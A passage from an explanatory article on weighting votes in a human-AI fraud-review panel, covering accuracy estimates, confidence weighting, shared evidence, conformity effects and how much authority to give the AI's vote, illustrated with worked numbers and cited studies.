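A tested record is only an estimate, and near the switching point a single result can make a big difference. Suppose the bank knows Ruth's and Omar's accuracies well but has tested a new AI on only ten transfers. Before the test, the bank treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), so both totals in the Beta model start at 1.

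If the AI got nine transfers right and one wrong, the totals become 10 and 2. The estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, and the AI controls every verdict. If one more of the ten had been wrong, the estimate would be 9/12, or 0.75, and the AI would have an ordinary vote.

An AI that is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten test transfers right. It would then take control, and the panel would lose 6.3 points. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of getting eight or fewer right, and the panel would lose 4.9 points by denying it control. With 100 test transfers, an AI needs 82 right answers to take control, and each mistake has only about a 0.5% chance.

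Using the raw share of right answers would be worse. An AI that got ten out of ten would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight, and no number of people could outvote it. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a gentler weight, the share of right answers minus one half, which can never exceed 0.5. Ruth's weight would then be 0.20 and Omar's 0.15, so an AI with ten out of ten would still outweigh them combined. With this weight, a large panel also can't make full use of one outstanding member.

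A better starting belief helps more. The bank can start a new AI at the average accuracy of earlier systems, as with new reviewers. If that average is 75% and the bank counts it as 15 right answers out of 20, an AI that gets nine out of ten right in the new test has an estimated accuracy of (15 + 9)/(20 + 10), or 0.80. The AI gets an ordinary vote until it has a longer record.

### How much imperfect trust costs on average

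Bai and colleagues prove two results about how much the panel loses when estimates of its members' accuracy are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Both results assume that trust is unbiased, meaning that the true accuracy of members with a given trust value averages to that value. They also assume that members' mistakes are independent.

Suppose the bank's test gives many AI systems a trust value of 0.80. Half of them are actually right 70% of the time and half 90%, but the bank can't tell which are which. It gives each one an ordinary vote and expects its panels to be right 80.7% of the time. Panels with a weaker AI are right 76.3% of the time and panels with a stronger one 85.1%, so the average is exactly the 80.7% the bank expected.

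Bai and colleagues call this stability of correctness. When trust is unbiased, the accuracy the bank expects equals the accuracy it gets on average, however widely the true values vary. This holds only on average across panels, so a bank that has bought one of the weaker systems will still get less accuracy than it expected.

Stability of optimality concerns how much better the bank could do if it knew each member's true accuracy. In the example, it would let the stronger systems decide and give the weaker ones an ordinary vote. Its average accuracy would be halfway between 90% and 76.3%, or 83.15%, so not knowing costs it 2.45 points. The loss is not zero, but Bai and colleagues prove that it can't exceed a limit:

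largest possible loss = (1 − expected accuracy) / 2 × sum of d / (1 − trust) over all members

Here, d is the largest possible gap between a member's true accuracy and the bank's trust in them. Ruth's and Omar's accuracies are known, so d is zero for them. For the AI, d is 0.10, and the limit is 0.193/2 × 0.10/0.20, or 4.8 points. Better testing lowers both d and the limit. In simulations with identical members, adding more members hardly changed the loss.

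An estimate can be right on average for one AI without being "unbiased" in the sense required here. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and the bank's test is equally likely to put it at 70% or 90%. The test results average 80%, which is correct, but an AI that the bank puts at 90% isn't right 90% of the time. After a low result, the bank uses a simple majority and expects to be right 76.3% of the time, but is right 80.7% of the time. After a high result, it lets the AI decide and expects 90%, but gets 80%. On average, it expects 83.15% and gets 80.35%.

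Choosing between vendors can cause the same problem. If five AI systems are each right 80% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will get nine or more cases right in a ten-case trial. A bank that buys the top scorer and treats its trial score as its accuracy will usually overestimate how accurate the system is. Testing that system again on new transfers would give a fairer estimate.

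### Weights that vary from case to case

A single weight applies to every case, even though members are better at some than others. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of transfers to companies and 70% of transfers to individuals, and the panel sees equal numbers of each. One overall record puts the AI at 80%, so the panel is right 80.7% of the time. With separate records, the panel could let the AI decide transfers to companies and give it an ordinary vote on the rest. By the same arithmetic as before, the panel's accuracy would rise to 83.15%.

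*Learning to Collaborate* (Jie, 2025) reports a much larger gain with two simulated experts, one able to recognise animals in small photographs and the other vehicles. The pair were right 81.8% of the time with fixed weights and 97.8% of the time with weights that depended on the photograph. But the program that set the weights included an image-recognition network already trained on the same categories, and real reviewers rarely have such neatly separated skills.

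In another of Jie's tests, the program drew two experts at random from a larger pool of experts with different strengths. Accuracy was about 70% to 75% when the program took account of who the experts were, and 66% to 68% when it used only the photograph. The program therefore has to account for both the type of case and which expert is good at it.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that if the combined error on each type of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's, a fixed weight can never achieve complementarity, meaning a lower average error than either has alone. In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease, with average errors of 0.75 and 0.50 of a grade. On half of the cases, the doctor's error is 1.15 and the algorithm's is 0.20. On the other half, the doctor's is 0.35 and the algorithm's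 is 0.80. Giving the doctor half the weight on every case produces an average error of about 0.63. Giving the doctor a quarter of the weight where the algorithm is better, and three quarters where it is worse, reduces the average error to 0.45, which is lower than either's alone.

That doesn't contradict the panel's score of 80.7%, which is higher than any member's even with fixed weights. Donahue and colleagues' assumption suits one person who combines their own view with an algorithm's. When three members vote independently, the majority can be right more often than any of them on the same type of case, because two correct votes outvote a wrong one.

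### Stated confidence as a weight

Members can also say how sure they are of each answer. If a member gives a probability c of being right, the panel can weight that vote by ln(c/(1 − c)). *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* predicts how sure a group will be by adding up people's confidence in this form and multiplying the total by a factor fitted to the data. The method builds on *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021), which describes such voting as theoretically optimal if the ratings are independent and accurate.

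Accurate confidence could help the panel a lot. Suppose Ruth's 70% is an average over two kinds of transfer. On half of them she is sure and right 90% of the time, and on the other half she is guessing. When she is sure, her weight of 2.20 exceeds Omar's and the AI's combined, so the panel is right 90% of the time. When she is guessing, her weight is zero, so the AI decides and is right 80% of the time. The panel's average is 85%, compared with 80.7% with fixed weights.

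But people often misjudge how likely they are to be right. Suppose Ruth answers no to a transfer and says she is 95% sure, while Omar answers yes at 60% and the AI answers yes at 80%. Ruth's no outweighs the two yes votes by 2.94 to 1.79. If she is right only 75% of the time when she says 95%, her weight should be 1.10, and the verdict should be yes. The bank can correct for this by recording how often each member is right at each level of confidence, then using those figures in place of the stated ones.

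In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims after reading a debate between two AI systems. People were right in 61.3% of all judgments and in 75.0% of those they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Their confidence was therefore informative, but too high to use as a probability without correction. The researchers also combined the judgments into group votes. After the debate, these were right 62.5% of the time with equal votes and 65.3% of the time with votes weighted by confidence. Weighting helped about as much before the debate, but a difference of under three percentage points is too small to settle which rule is better.

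Weighting votes by reported confidence may help groups of three less than groups of other sizes. In a visual search task, *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* found that this weighting was never worse than a standard majority. It was significantly better for groups of two and of four to eight people, but made no significant difference for groups of three or nine. Even-sized groups have an obvious reason to benefit, because confidence can break their ties.

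AI systems can state their confidence too. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers took 16 answers to each question from a small language model and weighted them by its stated confidence. This worked better than counting the answers equally, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model could rank its answers to some extent, not that its scores were accurate probabilities, and they recommend testing the method on the intended task before using it. Because all 16 answers came from one model, the result doesn't show how much weight to give that model relative to Ruth.

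An alternative is to estimate a person's chance of being right without asking them. *Who Should I Trust*, the study of income predictions described earlier, did this in four steps:

1. It collected a person's answers to a small number of cases.
2. It fitted simple decision rules that imitated those answers.
3. The person corrected any rules that did not match how they decided.
4. It applied the rules to similar past cases and checked how often they gave the right answer.

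*Who Should I Trust* used these estimates to present advice to one person, but a panel could turn them into voting weights. If Omar's rules would have caught most past frauds resembling today's transfer, his vote could count for more. The estimate would be poor if he relied on something the rules left out, such as the tone of an email.

Varying the weights is worthwhile only when members' accuracy changes from case to case, the bank can predict those changes, and they are large enough to alter some verdicts. Keeping separate records for a few types of payment is a sensible start. The bank can add members' stated confidence later if a record of it shows that it helps. Using stated confidence becomes dangerous when a misleading AI has made people confidently wrong, as Baker and colleagues warn, so members should state their confidence before they see the AI's answer.

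### Asking a second person only when needed

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple procedure that needs no weights. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

This gives the same verdicts as a simple majority of all three. When Ruth and the AI agree, they have two of the three votes, so Omar couldn't change the result. When they disagree, his vote would have decided it anyway.

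The AI is right 80% of the time and Ruth 70%, and they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens on 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80, or 38%, of transfers. Omar looks only at those transfers, and the panel is still right 80.7% of the time. The bank needs an average of 1.38 human judgments per transfer instead of 2, or 31% fewer. If Omar went first, he and the AI would disagree on 41% of transfers, so starting with Ruth takes slightly fewer judgments.

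Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos, and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. They compared it with a majority of three people, in which the third person answers only if the first two disagree. The procedure was more accurate on all six datasets, by margins ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one set of skin images. It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, and it beat majorities of up to 15 people.

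In every dataset, though, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree. The machines were better than the average person, and their mistakes overlapped with people's, which left little for a human vote to add. The panel's own numbers show that this can happen even with independent mistakes. Once the AI is above 81.25%, a simple majority holds it back, and so does the tree. The results therefore support replacing one of three human votes with an AI's, but they don't show that adding people makes a good AI more accurate. (A bank may still want a person behind every verdict, which the tree guarantees.)

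The teams were all combinations of answers that people had already given alone. Nobody used the procedure at work, so the study can't show whether Ruth would take less care if she knew that Omar might catch her mistakes. Omar would also know that every transfer sent to him had caused a disagreement. His record would come mostly from those transfers, which are probably harder than average. The bank should also send him a random sample of the other transfers, without telling him which are which.

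The tree also lets the bank choose which mistakes to avoid. Many AI systems produce a probability of fraud, and the bank sets the level at which that probability counts as a yes. If the level is so low that the AI always answers yes, the panel blocks a transfer whenever either person answers yes. If it is so high that the AI always answers no, the panel blocks a transfer only when both people answer yes. Levels in between trade off missed frauds against false alarms. In each of the six datasets, at least one level let the panel catch more true cases and raise fewer false alarms than a majority of three people.

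## When members share evidence or sway one another

The voting calculations assumed that Ruth, Omar and the AI make unrelated mistakes. But they read the same files and may see each other's answers before they vote. These two facts could help explain the research finding that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to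 −0.07). Someone who knew which was better could therefore, on average, have done better by using only that one.

That average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which both patterns appeared with the same interface and with AIs that were right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule an AI.

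In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The results therefore mostly cover advice, and they can't show what happens when an AI's vote counts whether or not anyone agrees with it.

### What later studies add

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, using 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It is also too uncertain to show that the shortfall has grown since 2024. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples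 of 30 papers at each stage.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across studies, so the division of labour may not be the cause. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that the experiments had given people too little chance to learn. They went back to the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases with no feedback.

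When people received the AI's explanations but no feedback, combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback they tended to do better (g = 0.3), but this estimate comes from 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. It is still plausible that feedback helps people use explanations, because an explanation gives Ruth something to check, and she can learn which explanations to believe only if she finds out who was right. The bank's investigations will eventually tell her, though perhaps weeks later, when she has forgotten the case.

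### How shared evidence gets counted twice

Another possible cause is the evidence itself. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, present a mathematical model from MIT of one person who answers a yes-or-no question with an AI's help. The result depends on:

- the capability of the person and of the AI, which measures how informative each one's evidence is
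- the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has
- the person's awareness of the overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (full)
- the person's trust, which here means the weight they put on the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight.

Someone who is unaware of the overlap treats shared evidence as if it were independent. This is called correlation neglect.

Suppose Ruth has 200 small clues about a payment, all equally informative, and an AI has 50. With an overlap of 0.9, Ruth already has 45 of the AI's clues. If she adds the AI's evidence to her own at full weight, she gains five new clues but counts 45 old ones twice. Those 45 will sometimes point the wrong way by chance, and each now counts twice as much as each of her other 155. The damage from double-counting can exceed the benefit of the new clues.

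In the model, a person or AI with capability C is right with probability Φ(√(C/2)), where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If Ruth's capability is 2, she is right Φ(1) of the time alone, or 84.1%. When she neglects the overlap, her accuracy with the AI's help is:

accuracy = Φ( (H + tA) / √(2(H + t²A + 2tAλ)) )

Here H is her capability, A is the AI's, t is her trust and λ is the overlap. The top of the fraction is the strength of the evidence and the bottom is its noise. The last term, 2tAλ, is the penalty for double-counting.

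With the clues above, A is 0.5. At full trust, the top is 2.5 and the bottom is √(2 × 3.4), or 2.61. The ratio is 0.96, which makes the team right 83.1% of the time, one percentage point less than Ruth alone. A much weaker AI, with a capability of 0.1, would have only ten clues and share nine of them with her. The team would then be right 83.7% of the time. So the more capable AI does more harm, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

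This is only true up to a point. Accuracy is lowest when the AI's capability is about 0.57, and it recovers to 84.1% at 1.6. When the AI's capability is 0.5, the team does worse than Ruth alone but far better than the AI alone, which is right only 69.1% of the time. The example therefore doesn't support the university's press release, carried by WebWire as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, which describes teams with high overlap and strong neglect as worse than either member alone.

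Kong and colleagues divide the possible cases into three regions. The person alone is most accurate in the impairment region, the team in the complementarity region, and the AI alone in the automation region. The table gives the boundaries for Ruth at full trust and with complete neglect, using the AI's own accuracy instead of its capability.

| Overlap | Ruth alone is best | The team is best | The AI alone is best |
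|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | AI below 99.2% | AI above 99.2% |
| 0.5 | Never | AI below 89.8% | AI above 89.8% |
| 0.9 | AI below 81.4% | AI from 81.4% to 85.0% | AI above 85.0% |

If the AI's information is mostly different from Ruth's, almost any AI improves her decisions. If their information mostly overlaps, the team does better than either of them alone only when the AI's accuracy is close to hers. Someone fully aware of the overlap who gave the AI the right weight would never do worse with its help than either would alone, so in this model the losses all come from how people combine the evidence.

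### Why less trust can help

If Ruth can't tell which of the AI's clues are new, she can limit the damage by giving them all less weight. With an overlap of 0.9 and an AI capability of 0.5, her accuracy changes as follows.

| Ruth's trust in the AI | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1% |
| 0.5 | 83.9% |
| 0.13 | 84.2% |
| 0 (ignores the AI) | 84.1% |

The best weight for Ruth to give the AI is about 0.13, but this improves her accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points over working alone because the AI adds so little to what she already knows. An equally capable AI whose information didn't overlap with hers would raise her accuracy to 86.8% at full trust. Giving the AI different information would therefore help this team far more than adjusting how much Ruth trusts it.

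Low trust hurts the team when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 0.9, halving Ruth's trust lowers the accuracy an AI needs to help her from 81.4% to 78.1%. But it also slightly lowers the accuracy at which the AI alone does better than the team, from 85.0% to 84.8%. This complicates the advice to calibrate trust, because Ruth could know exactly how accurate the AI is and still give its answer too much weight. The right weight also depends on how much of the AI's evidence she has already used.

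### What people did in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates come from 315 of the workers, who gave an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's response.

Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% of the time with the AI's help, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight (0.285). At that weight, someone who was 60% sure of one answer would switch to another only if the AI was about 81% sure of it. At full weight, and with no overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, they would switch as soon as the AI was more than 60% sure.

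Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers with Llama scored 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from Llama's own 78.7%. This fits the earlier finding that human-AI combinations fall short mainly when the AI is the stronger partner.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if workers had relied on the AI more sensibly. Whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The workers could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use, and sometimes see that it was wrong.

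The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, well below the dangerous level of 0.9. It was highest in maths, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. At the workers' level of trust, an AI could make them perform worse than they did alone only if the overlap exceeded about 0.86. The data ruled out the possibility that people completely ignored the overlap, but couldn't show how aware of it they were. In this dataset, then, people lost accuracy mainly by underusing a strong AI, and double-counting remains a theoretical risk.

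Overlap could be a more serious risk at the bank, where Ruth and the AI read the same invoice, the same payment history and perhaps the same list of suspect suppliers, than in ChatBench, where workers answered exam questions from memory. A researcher interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy also reports that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and an AI's. The bank can't assume that its overlap is as low as 0.1 without checking.

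### Shared mistakes on a voting panel

In Kong and colleagues' model, one person makes the decision, but shared evidence also harms a panel that votes. On the panel that reviews large transfers, Ruth is right 70% of the time, Omar 65% and the AI 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, Ruth and the AI are both wrong on 6% of transfers (0.30 × 0.20), and a simple majority is right 80.7% of the time.

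Now suppose that Ruth and the AI are each as accurate as before, but rely on the same out-of-date list of suppliers and are both wrong on 15% of transfers. They are both right on 65% and disagree on the other 20%, where Omar decides and is right 65% of the time. The panel's accuracy is 65% + 0.20 × 65%, or 78%, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone.

Very little sharing is needed to make the panel worse than the AI alone. This happens once Ruth and the AI are both wrong on more than 8.3% of transfers. Log-odds weights based on individual records wouldn't reveal the problem, because they treat mistakes as independent and still give the AI an ordinary vote.

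The bank can check whether Ruth and the AI share evidence or influence each other with data it already has. If they erred independently, it should expect both to be wrong on about 60 of 1,000 transfers with known outcomes. If the count is 150, they are sharing evidence or influencing each other. The bank should make this comparison separately for easy and hard transfers, because members also tend to be wrong together on difficult cases.

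Copying has a similar effect and can be even harder to see. Suppose the AI is right only 70% of the time, the same as Ruth. With independent votes, the panel is right 76.3% of the time. If Ruth starts copying the AI, her own record stays at 70%, but the panel's accuracy drops to 70% because she and the AI outvote Omar whenever he disagrees. Reweighting the votes can't restore the lost accuracy, since Ruth's own judgment is no longer among them.

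*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of teams whose mistakes are correlated, but it predicts a gain even when members' confidence does not indicate who is right. In that case, it would give 90% for two members who are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. The correct figure is 80%, so the bank should not rely on the formula.

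### When several AIs agree

A bank might add more AIs to strengthen its panel. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, March 2026) tested how people respond to one, three or five of them. The main experiment had 260 participants, and a follow-up on how human-like the AIs seemed brought the total to 348. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters wanted to meet again. For each of 50 cases, they gave an answer, read every AI's prediction and explanation, and answered again. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

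In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three AIs than with one. Accuracy in the income task was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy in the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task, and when the five split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

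People responded strongly to unanimity. The table covers the cases with three AIs in which a participant's first answer differed from the AIs' majority.

| Task | Adopted the AIs' correct answer: unanimous / split | Kept own correct answer: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

When the AIs agreed, people accepted more good advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. For each kind of case, the percentage of good advice accepted and the percentage of correct answers kept add up to roughly 100 (from 91 to 111), as they would if people switched equally often whoever was right. Unanimity therefore made people switch more often, but it doesn't seem to have made them better at judging when to switch.

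Switching more often to a unanimous panel's answer can still be sensible, because agreement between AIs is evidence that the answer is right. That evidence is weaker when the AIs tend to make the same mistakes. If three AIs with 70% accuracy made independent mistakes, their unanimous answer would be right about 93% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers. But Tsuchiya and Baba took all their AIs for a task from one collection of simple programs trained on the same 500 cases, so the AIs probably shared some mistakes. Nobody told participants how much to discount the agreement for shared mistakes.

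Some people also felt social pressure. One participant in the dating task, faced with a majority of AIs, reported feeling "I had to go along". Making the AIs seem more human did not affect accuracy or conformity on average, so the number of AIs that agree may matter more than how human they seem.

### Two AIs on a quiz team

People who know their subject also use agreement as a cue. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues organised trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, the teams chose two AIs from a pool of 16. On questions the team answered together, the players first agreed on an answer without the AIs, then saw both AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

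The players were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored only 77.6%, so these teams achieved complementarity. The questions helped, because the organisers had them written so that people and AIs would struggle with different things and so have low overlap, in the MIT model's terms.

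Teams switched to the AIs' answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct one, but switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. Players cited agreement between the AIs as their reason for 54.8% of revised answers, and confidence scores for only 2.2%. Ignoring the scores was reasonable, because when players did go by them, they were right 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

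Agreement did the most harm when it supported a mistake. If the players were wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had been right gave up their answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. (The paper also puts missed correct answers at just 3.9% overall. That is hard to square with an 82% switching rate unless the two figures have different denominators.)

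Players couldn't judge how much weight to give agreement between AIs. Several of the 16 AIs used the same underlying language models, but they all played under nicknames, so players couldn't tell whether two AIs that agreed were separate sources.

The teams improved with practice. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. This is consistent with Berger and colleagues' argument about learning, although the later rounds also had different questions. In 5.5% of cases, teams found the correct answer when neither they nor the AIs had it at first. Discussion can therefore produce an answer that counting the original votes could not, at least for open questions with many possible answers.

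### An AI that talks too much

An AI can also affect a decision by changing how the people treat each other. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, which Nixon, Choi and colleagues published in July 2026. Small groups of students had about 18 minutes to decide, by text chat, whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Sixteen of the 33 groups had two students and an AI that took the part of a fellow student, and the other 17 had three students.

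The AI was the most talkative member of every group it joined, yet its messages contained less new information than the students'. Students in those groups responded less to what their teammates wrote than students in all-student groups did (an average score of 0.065 against 0.098), and their own messages drew less response (0.068 against 0.099). They also felt that influence was less equally shared. Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation, though this correlation (−0.52) is based on only 16 groups. The differences between the two kinds of group appeared from the start and did not grow.

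These results may be partly due to group size. A student in an AI group had only one other student to respond to, while a student in a control group had two. A fairer comparison would include pairs of students with no AI. The question also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups decided any worse.

It does suggest how a talkative AI could harm a panel that discusses its cases. If the AI repeats what is already in the file, it adds to the overlap without adding evidence, and Ruth may start to count one point as three because she has read it three times. Omar may have phoned the supplier and learned something nobody else knows. If Ruth is busy answering the AI, she is less likely to ask him about it.

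An AI could instead help people share what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a November 2026 experiment with 414 people, groups chose between candidates when different members knew different things about them. The paper reports that an AI that facilitated the whole group was best at bringing out information about the right candidate. In half of those groups, two or three participants had access to information about all of that candidate's exceptional qualities. A group may not use the information it has, but an AI that asks Omar what he found out seems more useful to the panel than one that keeps restating its own view.

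### Voting before talking

The simplest protection against influence is to collect every vote before anyone sees anyone else's. Ruth, Omar and the AI each submit an answer, a confidence rating and a one-line reason, which the system locks before showing them to the others. The AI's vote has to be locked too, because a language model that sees Ruth's answer may shift its own answer towards hers.

None of these experiments directly compared panels that voted first with panels that talked first. The case for the rule is that it takes very little effort and preserves Ruth's own judgment, which is lost if she copies another member's answer. It also gives the bank the first answers it already needs for its records.

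The bank then has to decide whether discussion may change the verdict. A reasonable policy is to discuss only the payments on which the votes differ, and to let members change their vote only if they can name a fact they didn't have before, such as a change to the supplier's bank details last week. This would let Omar's phone call change the verdict without giving the AI extra influence for sounding confident.

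The bank should keep both sets of votes and compare them once the outcomes are known. Suppose discussion changes 40 verdicts, making 24 right and 16 wrong. That is a net gain of eight, but a result at least that good would happen about 13% of the time if discussion did nothing useful. The bank would need more cases before concluding that the meetings were worth the time.

Voting first stops members from influencing one another, but the same supplier list can still mislead all three. To reduce overlap, the bank has to change what members look at. For example, the AI could search the payment history while Ruth checks the documents and Omar contacts the supplier. Each might be slightly less accurate with only part of the file, but the panel could still be more accurate overall. In the earlier example, Ruth and the AI were wrong together on 15% of transfers, and the panel was right 78% of the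 time. If separate files lowered Ruth's accuracy from 70% to 68% but made her mistakes independent of the AI's, the panel would be right 79.9% of the time.

When members have to share a file, the AI's report can at least list the facts Ruth already has under one heading and anything new from other sources under another. Kong and colleagues suggest going further and training AIs to supply what people lack, instead of only making them more accurate. The bank could approximate this when it chooses a vendor by testing each AI on the payments that Ruth and Omar got wrong. An AI that is right 78% of the time overall but catches many of their mistakes may help the panel more than one that is right 80% of the time but misses the same frauds they do.

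The same caution applies to adding AIs. Before the bank gives a second system its own vote, it should find out which underlying model the system uses and count how often both systems are wrong on the same case. If they nearly always make the same mistakes, they should share one vote. Reviewers should also know about this overlap, so that they don't treat matching answers as independent opinions.

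Finally, the bank should show reviewers how their disagreements turned out. Ruth could receive a weekly list of the payments on which she and the AI differed, with both their reasons and the correct answer. This would combine explanation and feedback, which looked most promising in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis. The list should also include some payments on which everyone agreed but was wrong.

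## Deciding what authority the AI's vote has, and checking the result

Feedback will help Ruth and Omar judge the AI better, but the bank still has to decide whose answer stands in the meantime. So far, the weight of the AI's vote has depended on its accuracy. That only makes sense for questions with a correct answer, and some of the panel's questions won't have one.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

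Whether a transfer is fraudulent is a question of fact, because an investigation can settle it.

Suppose the panel also has to decide whether Ruth or Omar works on Christmas Eve, or whether the bank should freeze an elderly customer's account without warning after one odd transfer. No investigation will reveal who was right, so nobody has an accuracy to put into the log-odds formula. (Some philosophers think the second question does have a correct answer, but the bank would still have no results to score anyone against.)

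On questions like these, members get a vote because they have to live with the result, as Ruth and Omar do with the Christmas rota. The AI doesn't have to live with the result, yet on a panel of three its vote would settle every question on which the two people disagree. The bank would be leaving its most contested choices to whoever configured the AI.

Many decisions, including whether to block a transfer, involve both facts and values. If the bank's managers decide that a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should block any transfer with more than a 10% chance of fraud. The AI can help estimate that chance, and it can tell the managers how many honest customers the panel would block at each threshold. The managers should set the nine-to-one ratio themselves, since they answer to the customers.

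An AI can also help people choose between values without having a vote. Adobe Research's *TeamFusion* gives each team member an AI proxy that argues for that person's preferences in a structured discussion. Letting a proxy cast the vote is riskier. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes an AI that advised its owner how to vote on proposals. After receiving a new version of one proposal, it switched to recommending a vote in favour, which the owner saw as a serious vulnerability. If Omar had a proxy like that, someone could win his vote by rewording the question.

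### Five kinds of authority

On questions of fact, the AI could have anything from no vote to the final word. The table gives the panel's accuracy on large transfers, assuming everyone's mistakes are independent. Ruth is right on these transfers 70% of the time and Omar 65%.

| The AI's role | Panel's accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | If the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
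| Adviser | Depends on how people use the advice | Depends on how people use the advice |
| Tie-breaker when Ruth and Omar disagree | 80.7% | 85.1% |
| Equal voter | 80.7% | 85.1% |
| Voter with a log-odds weight | 80.7% | 90% |
| Final decider | 80% | 90% |

An AI adviser without a vote can still change a decision, so responsibility is less simple than it looks when the decision is left with people. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that biased recommendations from language models altered people's hiring decisions. Ruth could therefore be formally responsible for a mistake that began with the AI.

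This panel reaches the same verdicts whether the AI breaks ties or votes as an equal, as in the confirmation tree described earlier, but a tie-breaker is needed only for the 44% of transfers on which Ruth and Omar disagree. The bank should still run the AI on every transfer, because otherwise it will never learn how often the AI would have been right when Ruth and Omar were both wrong.

When the AI has an equal vote, at least one person has voted for every verdict. This is no longer guaranteed once the AI's vote outweighs both people's votes combined. If the AI is right 90% of the time and decides every case, then on 14% of transfers the bank will issue a verdict that neither Ruth nor Omar voted for. The AI would be right on about two thirds of those, so there's a good case for following it, but somebody has to be able to explain those verdicts to a customer.

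### Letting the most confident member decide

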